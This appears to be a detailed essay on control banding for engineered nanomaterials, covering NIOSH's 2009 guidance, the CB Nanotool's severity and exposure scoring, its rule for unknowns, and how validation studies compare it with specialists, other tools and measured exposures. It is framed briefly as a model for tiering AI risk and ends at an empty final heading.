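# Control banding for nanomaterials as a template for tiering AI risk

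## What control banding is, and what NIOSH advised in 2009

Control banding is a method for choosing how strictly to contain a hazardous substance at work. The user sorts the substance into one of a few categories by harmfulness and the task into one of a few by likely exposure. Together, the two categories determine the level of protection, such as a fume hood or a sealed enclosure. Drug and chemical companies developed the method in the 1980s and 1990s for substances whose toxicity nobody had yet measured well. In the 2000s, safety specialists proposed it for engineered nanomaterials, which are deliberately made with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The nanomaterials case is a possible model for AI risk tiers because developers and regulators of AI systems must also choose safeguards before anyone has measured the dangers well.

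### The ordinary method, and why it failed for nanomaterials

Workplace safety normally starts with measurement. A specialist uses a small pump to sample the air around the worker's nose and mouth, measures how much of the substance it contains, and compares the result with an occupational exposure limit, the highest concentration in workplace air that an organization recommends or allows. If the reading is too high, the employer adds ventilation or other controls until it drops. *Qualitative Risk Characterization and Management of Occupational Hazards* (2009), a review of control banding by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), dates the first such limits to Germany in the late 19th century. The method has a good record, but most chemicals in commerce still have no exposure limit.

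*Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment* (Paik, Zalk and Swuste, 2008) lists four conditions that must hold before an air measurement is much use for judging risk, and only one of them held for nanoparticles.

1. The sample must represent what the worker breathes. This one holds. Nanoparticles approach the size of molecules, so inertia and gravity hardly affect them and they follow the air into the sampler.
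2. Specialists must agree on what to measure. For ordinary dusts the usual answer is mass per cubic metre of air. For nanoparticles some researchers favoured total surface area and others the number of particles, with no international consensus.
3. Instruments must exist for that quantity. The commercial counters of the time registered particles up to 1,000 nanometres across, ten times the upper bound of the nanoscale, so their readings mixed nanoparticles with much else.
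4. Someone must know the level at which harm begins. Toxicological data were scarce and human studies almost absent.

The lack of agreement on what to measure was probably the most serious problem, because it also held back the development of instruments and exposure limits. Experiments gave good reasons for the disagreement. NIOSH's *Approaches to Safe Nanotechnology* (2009), a guide for employers and safety staff, describes studies in which rats received equal masses of fine and ultrafine dust. The ultrafine dust caused more lung inflammation and tumours. When researchers expressed the dose as surface area instead, the results for poorly soluble dusts of low toxicity were consistent across particle sizes. Surface area does not explain every difference in toxicity, however, since crystalline silica inflames the lung far more than those dusts do at the same surface area.

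Particle counts could also mislead, because they included particles from other sources. In one plant that bagged carbon black, the peaks in the count came from nearby forklift trucks and gas burners, not the bagging.

Nor could employers safely borrow the limit for the nearest ordinary material. Carbon nanotubes, hollow carbon fibres of nanometre width, are chemically close to graphite, for which the US legal limit was 5 milligrams per cubic metre. From experiments on mice, NIOSH researchers estimated that workers who breathed nanotubes at that concentration for 20 days might develop lung lesions. An employer could have followed the ordinary method to the letter, stayed under the limit for graphite and still put people at risk. (Limits for particular nanomaterials came later.)

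### Three kinds of band

Control banding starts with the controls. Workers may encounter any number of chemicals, but according to NIOSH's review, there are only four or five broad ways to protect them. An assessor can choose among these with much cruder information than setting a safe concentration would require.

The crude information comes in two parts. A hazard band is a category for how harmful a material could be. An exposure band is a category for how likely workers are to take the material in, which most schemes estimate from the quantity in use and from how easily it gets into the air: volatility for a liquid and, for a powder, dustiness, meaning how readily it becomes airborne when someone handles it. The two together determine the control band, the level of protection. The usual version for chemicals has four control bands:

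- good working practice and general ventilation
- local exhaust ventilation, which draws air away at the point where the substance escapes
- enclosure of the whole process
- expert advice

The last of these is really a way out of the scheme, for cases that a simple table should not decide.

Most schemes combine hazard and exposure in such a table. INRS, a French research institute, wrote the combination as a formula, which companies use to decide which chemicals to study first:

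$$\text{score} = 10^{D-1} \times 3.16^{E-1}$$

Here $D$ is the hazard class and $E$ is the class of potential exposure, each running from 1 to 5. Since 3.16 is about the square root of 10, one step up in hazard counts as much as two steps up in exposure. Any banding scheme implies some relative weighting of hazard and exposure, though it is harder to see in a table.

### From drug companies to COSHH Essentials

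Zalk and Nelson (2008), in *History and Evolution of Control Banding*, credit the drug industry of the late 1980s and early 1990s with the first exposure controls of this type. Companies had to protect staff who handled new and increasingly potent compounds before toxicology data were available. A 1996 scheme sorted active ingredients into five hazard categories, modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous microorganisms. Chemical manufacturers took a similar approach. A 1992 scheme for plants handling aromatic amines and related compounds, some of which cause cancer, matched four grades of evidence about cancer to four grades of plant design and operation. These early schemes based controls on toxicity, without estimating how much a worker was likely to breathe in.

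The version of control banding that spread came from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. British rules from the late 1980s, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health (COSHH) regulations, required employers to assess the risks of the chemicals they used. In an HSE telephone survey of 1,000 users of chemicals, only 35% had heard of the regulations and only 19% properly understood exposure limits. Most worked at sites with fewer than ten full-time staff, and setting more exposure limits would have done little for them.

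HSE's *COSHH Essentials* (1999) is a scheme that a manager with no training in toxicology could use. The manager looks up the substance's risk phrase, a standard European warning such as "toxic by inhalation", on the supplier's data sheet. The phrase places the substance in one of five hazard bands. The manager then picks one of three levels for quantity and one of three for dustiness or volatility, and states the type of task. The scheme then gives one of four control approaches and a guidance sheet on how to apply it to that task.

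A small firm can use COSHH Essentials without paying for a toxicologist because toxicologists have already classified the substance and assigned its risk phrase to a band. Often nobody has done this for a new nanomaterial. COSHH Essentials can work without an exposure limit, but it still needs the toxicology behind the risk phrase, so any banding tool for nanomaterials needs another way to assign a band when that toxicology is missing.

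### What NIOSH advised in March 2009

NIOSH released public drafts of its nanotechnology guidance in 2005 and 2006 and published the final version in March 2009. In it, NIOSH argued for precaution because the available evidence suggested harm and better evidence would take time to get.

Much of the evidence concerned carbon nanotubes. In one experiment, researchers injected mice in the abdomen with 50 micrograms of nanotubes or asbestos. Within a week, long nanotubes had caused inflammation and lesions much like those from long asbestos fibres, while short, tangled ones had not. Injection into the abdomen does not closely mimic inhalation, and NIOSH noted that nobody had yet published a study of workers exposed to the few engineered nanoparticles that researchers had tested in animals. Toxicology studies are slow and, according to the guidance, "fall behind the pace of production and use".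 An inventory of consumer products that used nanotechnology had grown from 212 entries in March 2006 to 609.

NIOSH therefore concluded that employers should take the fairly modest precaution of keeping exposure as low as they reasonably could in the meantime. The agency did not call for a halt to production, and it judged the evidence too limited to recommend specific medical screening of workers.

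NIOSH recommended protective measures based on the hierarchy of controls, a standard ranking that favors dealing with a hazard as close to its source as possible. An employer first tries to eliminate the hazard by changing the design, then to substitute a less hazardous material. Next come engineering controls such as enclosure and ventilation, then administrative controls such as procedures and shift patterns, and finally personal equipment such as respirators and gloves. The first two options will often be unattractive for nanomaterials, because the reactivity that worries toxicologists is also part of what makes the material useful. Employers therefore rely mostly on engineering controls.

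A diagram in the guidance shows that those controls should be stricter when there is more material, when the task takes longer, and when the material's physical form lets particles escape more easily. A small amount of nanomaterial in a wet slurry needs less strict controls than a large amount of loose powder. Material embedded in a solid typically needs no engineering controls unless someone cuts or grinds it.

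This resembles an exposure band, but the diagram sets no thresholds and does not include harmfulness as a variable. The guidance does tell employers to consider hazardous properties when they choose controls, and to start from what they know about the ordinary form of the material. It leaves them to judge how much weight to give that knowledge.

### Why familiar controls were good enough to recommend

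NIOSH could recommend controls for materials of unknown toxicity because engineers understood well how particles move through air. Whether exhaust ventilation captures a particle depends on that movement, not on the particle's toxicity.

Large particles have inertia, so when the air turns towards an exhaust inlet, some of them carry straight on and escape, especially those flung out by grinding. Nanoparticles have almost no inertia and follow the air. Diffusion also helps filters catch them, because the smaller particles are, the more they jitter at random and the more likely they are to hit a fibre and stick. Particles of intermediate size are the hardest to filter, because neither inertia nor diffusion brings many of them into contact with the fibres. The traditional estimate for the hardest size is about 300 nanometres, though for respirators with electrically charged filters it can be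 as low as 30 to 100.

Tests broadly supported this, though more strongly for some controls than for others. In experiments, filter materials caught particles better as size decreased, down to about 2.5 nanometres. Researchers saw particles bounce through a filter as gas molecules do, which some engineers had worried about, only when the particles were smaller than 2 nanometres. NIOSH tested five models of N95 respirator, a common disposable type, under deliberately harsh conditions and found that on average between 1.4% and 5.2% of 40-nanometre particles got through.

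Measurements from real workplaces were fewer. At one reactor that made nanoscale metals and metal oxides, local exhaust ventilation cut the average number of airborne particles by 96%. After a carbon nanotube laboratory installed controls, airborne mass fell from as much as 0.43 milligrams per cubic metre to an undetectable level. These results are encouraging, but two sites can't establish how well ventilation performs across an industry.

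The evidence was weakest for the protective equipment workers wear. NIOSH knew of no data on how many nanoparticles leak around the edge of a respirator, which for many uses is a bigger problem than leakage through the filter. In one test, a military garment let through roughly 20% to 60% of the particles. The case for using familiar controls was therefore strongest for ventilation and filters, which also rank higher in the hierarchy of controls.

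### What NIOSH said about control banding itself

NIOSH's March 2009 guidance contains no banding tool and is not the origin of control banding for nanomaterials. It mentions control banding once, in a list of research needs, where NIOSH proposes to evaluate the "suitability of control-banding techniques when additional information is needed". The CB Nanotool, the banding tool for nanoparticles that Paik and colleagues introduced, came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy.

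A NIOSH working group had already called control banding a potentially useful tool for small businesses in a 2006 conference abstract, *Potential Application of “Control Banding” for Safe Handling of Engineered Nanoparticles*. The group added that controls must be shown to work in a wide variety of circumstances before anyone applies them routinely without expert advice. The abstract carries a disclaimer that it does not represent agency policy.

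NIOSH published its fuller assessment in August 2009, in the separate review of control banding for workplace hazards in general. The review grew out of a report that the agency had commissioned from Deborah Imel Nelson and David Zalk. Zalk, who worked at Livermore, also helped develop the CB Nanotool, which may have added to the confusion over who made what.

NIOSH was interested in control banding but unconvinced. It said banding could be valuable, particularly for giving small and medium-sized firms practical advice where no exposure limit exists, and thought larger firms might use it mainly to decide which hazards to tackle first. It also said that banding does not replace exposure limits or remove the need to monitor the air and employ experts.

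NIOSH was not ready to recommend widespread use of control banding in the United States without further development and evaluation. It warned that the existing toolkits might not suit American workplaces and would need changes first. It also considered it critical that any control banding system keep up with changing conditions, both in how firms apply the controls and in how managers oversee them.

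## How the CB Nanotool turns missing data into a level of control

Toxicologists had not classified most nanomaterials, so Paik and colleagues replaced the risk phrases of COSHH Essentials with a questionnaire in which "unknown" is an answer that earns points. The user adds up one set of points for hazard (the severity score) and another for exposure (the probability score), each out of 100. A table converts the two scores into a risk level from RL1 to RL4, and each level corresponds to one control band.

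### The severity score

Thirteen factors make up the severity score. Eight concern the nanomaterial itself and carry 70 points. The other five concern the parent material, which is the same substance in its ordinary form, and carry 30. The points in the 2008 version are:

| Factor | Worst rating | Other ratings | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface reactivity | high: 10 | medium: 5; low: 0 | 7.5 |
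| Particle shape | tube or fibre: 10 | irregular: 5; compact or spherical: 0 | 7.5 |
| Particle diameter | 1–10 nm: 10 | 11–40 nm: 5; 41–100 nm: 0 | 7.5 |
| Solubility | insoluble: 10 | soluble: 5 | 7.5 |
| Causes cancer, reproductive harm, mutations or skin harm (four factors) | yes: 7.5 each | no: 0 | 5.625 each |
| Parent's exposure limit, in micrograms per cubic metre | 0–1: 10 | 2–10: 5; 11–100: 2.5; above 100: 0 | 7.5 |
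| Parent causes the same four kinds of harm (four factors) | yes: 5 each | no: 0 | 3.75 each |

Paik and colleagues chose properties that toxicologists already suspected. The points for diameter follow a standard model of how inhaled particles settle. Particles of 1 to 10 nanometres have roughly an 80% or greater chance of depositing somewhere in the respiratory tract, compared with 20% or greater for particles of 41 to 100 nanometres. Soluble particles still score 5, because they can do harm once they dissolve into the blood, so no material gets a severity score of zero. Surface area has no factor of its own, even though it predicted lung inflammation well in the rat studies. It affects the score indirectly, because small or irregular particles have more surface area for the same mass and both score higher.

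The parent material's exposure limit is often the firmest number available, but it counts for only 10 points. Some experts thought this was too little. Zalk, Paik and Swuste (2009) replied in *Evaluating the Control Banding Nanotool* that the effects that lower a limit, such as cancer, often also earn points under the other parent material factors, so a toxic parent can contribute up to 30 points. Carbon nanotubes also support a low weight, since the limit for graphite, their parent material, was badly misleading.

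### The probability score

Five factors make up the probability score:

| Factor | Worst rating | Other ratings | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustiness (or mistiness, for liquids) | high: 30 | medium: 15; low: 7.5; none: 0 | 22.5 |
| Amount of nanomaterial used | over 100 mg: 25 | 11–100 mg: 12.5; 0–10 mg: 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Workers with similar exposure | over 15: 15 | 11–15: 10; 6–10: 5; 1–5: 0 | 11.25 |
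| Frequency | daily: 15 | weekly: 10; monthly: 5; less often: 0 | 11.25 |
| Duration | over 4 hours: 15 | 1–4 hours: 10; 30–60 minutes: 5; shorter: 0 | 11.25 |

Dustiness carries the most points. It can also override the other four answers, because a task that releases no dust or mist goes into the lowest exposure band regardless of them. This covers, for example, nanotubes fixed to a solid surface or particles in an unstirred liquid. A reviewer objected that the rule ignores skin contact. Zalk and colleagues replied that skin exposure comes largely from airborne particles that have settled on surfaces, and that gloves can protect against the rest.

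The number of workers is the oddest factor, because a larger team makes it more likely that somebody will take in the material but does not raise any one person's exposure. The tool's developers kept it because Livermore has many researchers with different working habits, but accepted that a smaller organization might want to assign those 15 points to other factors.

### From two scores to a risk level

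The user finds the band for each score and reads off the risk level:

| Exposure | Low severity (0–25) | Medium severity (26–50) | High severity (51–75) | Very high severity (76–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (0–25) | RL1 | RL1 | RL2 | RL3 |
| Less likely (26–50) | RL1 | RL1 | RL2 | RL3 |
| Likely (51–75) | RL1 | RL2 | RL3 | RL4 |
| Probable (76–100) | RL2 | RL3 | RL4 | RL4 |

RL1 calls for general ventilation, RL2 for a fume hood or local exhaust ventilation, RL3 for containment and RL4 for specialist advice.

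The top two rows are identical, so in practice there are only three exposure bands, and the level of control stays the same until the probability score passes 50. Hazard also counts for slightly more than exposure. A material of very high severity needs containment even when exposure is extremely unlikely, but probable exposure to a low-severity material requires only a fume hood.

### The rule for unknowns

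An unknown factor gets 75% of its maximum points. Paik and colleagues acknowledged that 100% would be the most cautious choice, since it treats every unknown hazard as a high one, but rejected it as "over-conservative" and a needless burden on the people managing the work. Zalk and Paik (2009) wrote in *Control Banding and Nanotechnology* that with full points for unknowns, the tool would almost always assign the highest level of control. They wanted to protect workers without stifling research.

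One expert told the developers that Dutch companies using nanomaterials most often accepted no exposure at all because the risks were so uncertain, whereas the CB Nanotool potentially allows some. Zalk and colleagues reported that most of the experts they consulted thought the 75% rule seemed cautious enough, but they offered no calculation for that figure.

The bands suggest a reason for scoring unknowns at 75% of the maximum, whether or not it was the intended one. If nothing is known about an operation except that it involves nanoparticles, its severity and exposure scores are both 75, the top of the "high" severity and "likely" exposure bands. The result is RL3, containment. At 76%, the same operation would land in RL4, the top level, so 75% is the strictest whole percentage that keeps it in RL3.

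Because both scores start at the edge of their bands, even the smallest bad finding on severity or probability is enough to reach RL4. For example, if the parent material turns out to cause mutations, that factor rises from 3.75 to 5 points, which raises the severity score from 75 to 76.25.

Favourable findings change the result much less than unfavourable ones. To get from RL3 down to RL2, one of the two scores has to fall from 75 to 50 or below. No single finding takes more than 7.5 points off the severity score, so at least four are needed, and even three of the best possible findings leave it at 52.5, still in the high band. Low surface reactivity, a compact shape, a diameter above 40 nanometres and a negative cancer result would together be enough. But if a laboratory established that its nanomaterial causes no cancer, reproductive harm, mutations or skin harm, and everything else was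 unknown, the severity score would be 52.5 and the tool would still require containment.

The exposure score is easier to lower. Low dustiness removes 15 points, and the best rating on any one of the other four factors removes at least 11.25. Together, these reductions bring the score below 50. So a task with low dustiness drops to RL2 if it uses no more than 10 milligrams, involves at most five people, happens less than once a month, or takes under half an hour. A task that releases no dust or mist drops to RL2 whatever its other ratings. But while the hazard is wholly unknown, no combination of exposure ratings can bring a task down to RL1.

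This difference matters because toxicology studies can take years, while a supervisor can find out in a minute how often a task happens. The supervisor can often change the task as well, by working with wet material or in smaller batches. The incentive to make such changes is mostly good, since they reduce exposure, but it also encourages people to work backwards from the control they already have.

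Zalk and colleagues give the example of a job that involved grinding and shaping a nanomaterial product, for which the tool called for a control that the facility could not afford. The employee helping to fill in the form immediately began to consider which exposure factors could change. The safety specialist suggested measuring the air instead, and a particle counter showed nothing above background levels, so the facility kept its existing controls. This may well have been the right decision, but the risk level is supposed to describe the task before any controls. A low reading with the controls running is evidence that the controls work, not that the task creates little dust.

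### A worked case: carbon nanotubes on a fixed surface

One of the operations Paik and colleagues assessed grew carbon nanotubes on silicon in a tube furnace. The nanotubes were still firmly attached to the silicon when a researcher lifted the samples out with forceps.

The severity score was 60. Tubular shape, a diameter of 1 to 10 nanometres and insolubility gave 10 points each. Surface reactivity was unknown, for 7.5, and so were all four kinds of toxicity, for 22.5. The parent material added nothing, because it had a lenient exposure limit and none of the listed harms. (A preprint of the 2008 paper gives 2.5 points for such a limit, which would make the total 62.5. The 2009 evaluation gives 0, as does a reprint of the 2008 scale in a guide by IRSST, a workplace safety research institute in Quebec. Severity is high either way.)

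For exposure, the amount used scored 25 points, and the number of workers, the frequency and the duration scored 10 each. The total of 55 would have put the operation in the "likely" exposure band and required containment. But attached nanotubes release no dust, so the special rule put the operation in the lowest exposure band, which resulted in RL2, a fume hood or local exhaust. The laboratory's closed furnace already counted as containment, which is stricter than RL2.

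The result here depends on the answer about dustiness. With low dustiness, the probability score would have been 62.5 and the result RL3. With high dustiness, as when someone handles loose dry powder, the score would have been 85 and the result RL4. The same nanotubes can therefore need anything from a fume hood to specialist advice, depending on how people handle them, and the assessment no longer applies once somebody scrapes the tubes off.

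### The 2008 pilot

Paik and colleagues tried the tool on five operations, four at Livermore and one at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Safety staff visited each site and went through the work with the researchers.

| Operation | Severity score | Probability score | Result | Control in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making metal foams from nanoparticles | 65 | 75 | RL3 | containment |
| Making ceramic nanoparticles in a flame | 45 | 75 | RL2 | fume hood |
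| Growing carbon nanotubes on a surface | 60 | 55, overridden (no dust) | RL2 | containment |
| Milling and pressing ceramic nanoparticles | 57.5 | 75 | RL3 | fume hood |
| Drying a uranium dioxide sample | 66.25 | 65 | RL3 | containment |

Four of the five had adequate controls. The milling and pressing of ceramics needed an upgrade from a fume hood to containment.

Much of the severity scoring came from missing data. In all five operations, the nanomaterial's surface reactivity and all four kinds of toxicity were unknown, which added 30 points to each operation's severity score. For the flame-made ceramics, the whole score of 45 came from unknowns.

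The pilot also allows a rough check on the argument against giving unknowns 100% of the points. Recalculating the scores that way moves the flame-made ceramics from RL2 to RL3 and the uranium dioxide from RL3 to RL4, and leaves the other three operations unchanged. Zalk and Paik's claim that the highest level would almost always result is true of an operation about which nobody knows anything, but only one of these five would have reached RL4. The assessors knew the exposure factors in every case, and that was enough to keep the other four below it. At least in this small sample, a stricter rule would have been more workable than its critics suggested.

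Some of the results were also close. The two ceramic operations had the same probability score and got different results mainly because of particle size, which was under 10 nanometres in the milling operation and over 40 in the flame operation. If the milled particles had been over 40 nanometres, the milling operation would have scored 47.5 for severity and its fume hood would have passed. Three operations had the highest score that still counted as "likely" exposure, so any of them would have gone up one risk level if its team had grown past five people. The amount of material, the second most heavily weighted exposure factor, made no difference between the operations because all five used at least 400 milligrams and scored the maximum.

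The tool's broad agreement with existing controls is fairly weak evidence that it works, though Paik and colleagues took it as further validation. Safety specialists had chosen those controls by professional judgment, and the tool, developed largely at the same laboratory, codifies the same kind of judgment. The agreement suggests that the tool can reproduce what specialists would have recommended, which is useful for people who have no specialist, but it doesn't show whether the workers were safe.

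### Where the weights came from, and the 2009 revision

The CB Nanotool's developers called its weights educated "guesses". A team at Livermore, including the laboratory's medical director, the head of its nanoscale synthesis laboratory and safety specialists, settled the weights in more than 20 weekly meetings over six months. Where research gave no reason to rank one property above another, the team weighted them equally. Dustiness and amount together got 55 of the 100 exposure points because an earlier conceptual model had used only those two factors, and the exact split came from field experience. The thresholds suit small-scale research, and the developers expected large-scale manufacturing to need different ones.

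Because the tool adds up points, a single serious hazard can be lost in the total, and better weights would not fix this. Suppose a nanomaterial is known to cause both cancer and mutations but has the best possible rating on everything else. Its severity score is 20, which is low, and the tool recommends general ventilation unless exposure is probable. A material about which nobody knows anything scores 75. Few real carcinogens would rate so well on everything else, but the example shows why Paik and colleagues wanted experts to check the tool's recommendations.

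The 2008 tool was presented as a pilot, and Zalk and colleagues revised it the following year. They added the potential to cause asthma as a factor for both the nanomaterial and its parent material, bringing the number of severity factors to 15. To keep the totals the same, they cut the points for each kind of toxicity from 7.5 to 6 for the nanomaterial and from 5 to 4 for the parent. They also made the scale for the parent's exposure limit about ten times stricter. A parent now scores zero only if its limit is above 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, up from 100.

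Version 2.0 kept the exposure factors, the table of risk levels and the 75% rule. If every factor is unknown, the severity and probability scores are still both 75. One bad finding still leads to RL4, though the smallest now raises the severity score only to 76, and reaching RL2 still takes at least four reassuring hazard findings. *Occupational Exposure to Incidental Nanomaterials in Metal Additive Manufacturing* (2023), a study of metal 3D printing, still used this version.

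## How well the bands have performed

Researchers have compared banding tools with the judgment of safety specialists, with each other, and with measured exposures or exposure limits set later. Only comparisons with measurements or limits bear directly on whether workers are protected, and these are the rarest. Most of the research concerns the CB Nanotool, and the tool's developers did much of it.

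### Agreement with specialists

After the 2008 pilot, Zalk and colleagues applied the CB Nanotool to 27 more activities and compared its recommendations with the controls specialists had already chosen. The two matched in 16 cases, and the tool was stricter in eight and laxer in three. Its developers were pleased with this result because they wanted the tool to err on the safe side.

In all eight stricter cases, the tool called for a fume hood or local exhaust where the laboratory relied on general ventilation. Four of these cases involved mixed nanomaterial waste. The assessors presumably knew little about this waste, so points for unknowns probably raised the scores.

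The three laxer results matter more, because a mistake there leaves people exposed. In one of them, staff cut, ground and polished samples of seven materials, including carbon nanotubes. A specialist had required a fume hood or local exhaust, but the tool rated severity as medium and exposure as extremely unlikely, so it called only for general ventilation. The tool rated severity as high in four other activities that used only nanotubes. Scoring seven materials on one form may have hidden the most hazardous one.

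The 27 activities also reveal little about the upper half of the scale, since only one reached RL3 and none reached RL4.

*Can Control Banding be Useful for the Safe Handling of Nanomaterials?* (Eastlake, Zumwalde and Geraci, 2016) is a systematic review from NIOSH of studies that tried banding on real work with nanomaterials. Of 235 records, only the 2008 pilot and the 2009 evaluation qualified. Across their 32 activities, the tool's recommendations matched the specialist's in 19 (59%), were stricter in nine (28%) and were laxer in four (13%). The reviewers scored each study 8 out of 16 on a standard checklist, which meant a high risk of bias, and rated the overall evidence as very low in quality. Neither study explained why the specialists chose their controls or showed that those controls kept exposure acceptably low.

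Zalk and colleagues accepted that no gold standard existed. They argued that where a material has no exposure limit, a structured score may be worth more than one specialist's opinion. That is reasonable, but it weakens their own evidence, because a score's agreement with specialists doesn't count for much if specialists are unreliable here.

The match rate shows how the tool performs when experts use it, because a co-developer accompanied the local safety specialist on every assessment in the 2009 evaluation. A 2010 statement by the International Occupational Hygiene Association (IOHA) describes banding schemes as primarily for small and medium-sized firms that lack professional expertise. A manager at such a firm might get different answers.

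A later count, in the slides *Working With Engineered Nanomaterials* (Zalk, Chase and Paik, 2018), was slightly less favourable. The tool's recommendations for 36 operations at Livermore matched existing controls in 21 cases, were stricter in nine and were laxer in six. Livermore has since made the tool's recommendations mandatory.

### Agreement between tools

By the mid-2010s, several other organizations had built banding tools for nanomaterials. Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues (2018), in *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles*, ran the eight available tools on six materials. They assumed the same job each time, with one to five workers handling about 50 grams of dry powder a day, for up to four hours, five days a week, so any difference in the results came from the material or the tool.

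The table shows five of the tools. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, ANSES is a French health and safety agency, and the GoodNanoGuide is an online handbook. "Exhaust" means a fume hood or local exhaust ventilation. The last column gives the level of control implied by proposed exposure limits for the nanoscale material.

| Material | CB Nanotool | European Commission guidance | GoodNanoGuide | ISO and ANSES | Implied by proposed limits |
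|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amorphous silica | exhaust | specialist | specialist | specialist | exhaust |
| Titanium dioxide | containment | containment | containment | specialist | exhaust |
| Silver | containment | specialist | specialist | specialist | specialist |
| Nanocellulose | containment | containment | specialist | specialist | not compared |
| Graphene | containment | specialist | specialist | specialist | no limit found |
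| Carbon nanotubes | specialist | specialist | containment | specialist | varies widely |

All the tools recommended at least local exhaust ventilation for every material, but they often disagreed on controls beyond that minimum. An employer handling amorphous silica could be told to use a fume hood or to call in a specialist, depending on the tool.

### Adding findings up, or letting the worst one decide

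The tools disagreed mainly because they handle hazard differently. In the ISO and ANSES tools, the most serious single finding sets the hazard band. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes inhaled titanium dioxide as possibly causing cancer in humans, and that alone puts it in the highest band of both tools. In the CB Nanotool, a positive cancer finding for both the nanomaterial and its parent material adds only 10 points out of 100. Titanium dioxide scored 59 for severity, which led to a recommendation of containment.

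Adding up the findings can give a serious hazard too little weight. Using the worst finding to set the band always counts a serious hazard in full, but it puts many materials in the top band, where the tool no longer distinguishes between them. ISO and ANSES put all six materials in that band. Dunn and colleagues thought that tools with more varied results made better use of the data, but they could not say which approach was better while so much hazard data was missing.

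Missing data also pushed results toward higher bands. The ISO and ANSES tools assign the highest hazard band when hazard information is lacking, and they add at least one band when the user has to rely on data for the ordinary form of the material. Stoffenmanager Nano, a Dutch tool that ranks risks, has ready-made hazard bands for 19 common nanomaterials. For others, it uses the parent material's hazard, and if that is unknown too, it assigns the highest band. These rules are stricter than the CB Nanotool's 75% rule.

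The GoodNanoGuide shows how a rule for unknowns can go wrong. It has three hazard groups: materials known to be inert, materials whose reactivity and function are understood, and materials whose hazard is unknown. Carbon nanotubes and titanium dioxide went into the middle group because NIOSH had published detailed reviews of them. Silica, silver, graphene and nanocellulose went into the highest group because less was known about them. As a result, nanotubes needed only containment under the guide, while nanocellulose needed a specialist.

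Caution about nanocellulose may well be justified, but the NIOSH reviews did not find nanotubes safe. The groups reflect how much researchers know about a material more than how harmful it is, so a material can move down a group because studies have confirmed that it is dangerous. The CB Nanotool avoids this problem by always scoring a confirmed hazard higher than an unknown one.

But dustiness again made a large difference to the CB Nanotool's results. Nanotubes and graphene both scored 60 for severity, but nanotubes reached RL4 because tests had shown them to be very dusty. Nobody had published a dustiness test for graphene, so it got the points for "unknown" and reached only RL3. If graphene had proved as dusty, it would have reached RL4 too.

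Most tools give no criteria for rating dustiness as high, medium or low, so Dunn and colleagues had to set their own cut-offs. They called a powder highly dusty if more than 10% of it became breathable dust in a test. Titanium dioxide measured 7.2%, so a cut-off of 7% would have moved it up to RL4.

In *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials*, Sanchez Jimenez, Varet and colleagues (2016) tested how sensitive the tools are to their inputs. They varied the hazard and exposure data fed into four tools, including the CB Nanotool, and compared the classifications with experimental data. The tools' results differed from one another and from the experiments. For some tools, the supplier's data sheet did not always include the hazard information needed, so the user had to rely on expert judgment, even though control banding is meant to spare small firms the cost of an expert.

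### Measured exposure

*A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool* (2019), by Zalk, Paik and Chase, is the main test of the tool against measured exposures. It covers 28 activities at two research institutions. There was still no agreed way to measure exposure to nanoparticles, so the three combined real-time monitoring, filter samples and microscopy. They concluded that the controls the tool called for were enough in every case to keep workers' exposure within established limits or background levels.

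Zalk, Paik and Chase assessed their own tool, although they call the validation independent. That description has some basis, since their 2018 slides report that a third party took the samples for one set of 21 activities. Experienced hygienists sampled another 22 at Livermore, according to the same slides. It is unclear how these 43 activities relate to the 28 in the paper. A report on a 2018 workshop from IOHA gives a different figure, 30.

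The perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because the tool could be counted as right even when a weaker control would have been adequate. In one activity from the slides, staff weighed carbon nanotubes and mixed them into liquid. The tool assigned this activity RL3, which calls for containment. The work took place in a fume hood, and air samples from inside the hood, elsewhere in the laboratory and near the worker's face contained no detectable elemental carbon. The developers concluded that general ventilation would have been adequate, but they recommended a fume hood because of the uncertainties about nanotubes and recorded the measurements as supporting the tool's risk level.

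A recommendation could be two levels stricter than the measurements warranted and still pass. Too little protection is the worse error, so this is a defensible standard for worker safety. But a tool that recommended containment every time would probably also have passed. The validation is decent evidence that the CB Nanotool doesn't under-protect researchers who handle small quantities, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish one risk from another. The validation did not cover large-scale manufacturing.

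Measurements by other researchers were less reassuring. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sanchez Jimenez and colleagues counted airborne particles from cloisite, a clay with nanoscale layers. Three tools overestimated exposure when workers weighed the material and underestimated it when they extruded it. Sanchez Jimenez and colleagues wanted future tools to account for high process temperatures and how well the ventilation works.

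COSHH Essentials, the British scheme for ordinary chemicals, has a longer record, which Eastlake and colleagues summarize. Several studies found reasonable agreement between its exposure bands and measured air concentrations, though exposures from small quantities of volatile solvents could exceed the predicted range. In 2006, Rachael Jones and Mark Nicas examined vapour degreasing and bag filling and found many cases where the scheme recommended too little control. They urged employers to test installed controls by measuring air concentrations or how well the ventilation captures the substance.

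### Limits that came later

Exposure limits are another check on the bands, because toxicologists derive them from a fuller analysis of the evidence than a banding tool uses. The proposed limits for nanoscale materials are typically well below the legal limits for the most similar ordinary materials. In 2011, NIOSH recommended separate limits for fine and nanoscale titanium dioxide.

The CB Nanotool did fairly well on this check. For titanium dioxide, a fume hood or local exhaust should meet the proposed limits, and the tool called for containment, which is stricter. For carbon nanotubes, the proposed limits differ by a factor of 100 or more, but the tool assigned its top level, which was at least as strict as any of them required. For silica, the tool and the limits led to the same level.

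Silver was the exception. Its proposed exposure limits are below 1 microgram per cubic metre, which corresponds to the top level of control (RL4), but the CB Nanotool placed it one level lower. This was partly because silver was less dusty than nanotubes; had it been as dusty, it would have reached RL4. The tool's questions about the nanomaterial also don't cover the dose at which harm begins. A user can record whether silver nanoparticles are toxic in some way, but not that a very small amount is enough to do damage.

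One mismatch in four comparisons isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Dunn and colleagues also warned that none of the proposed limits was legally binding, and that researchers had not fully confirmed which air concentrations each type of control achieves. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the tool, because a limit depends only on the hazard, while a control band also reflects the task. For example, a powder that barely gets into the air may stay under a strict limit with weaker controls.

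### Kromhout's objection and the replies

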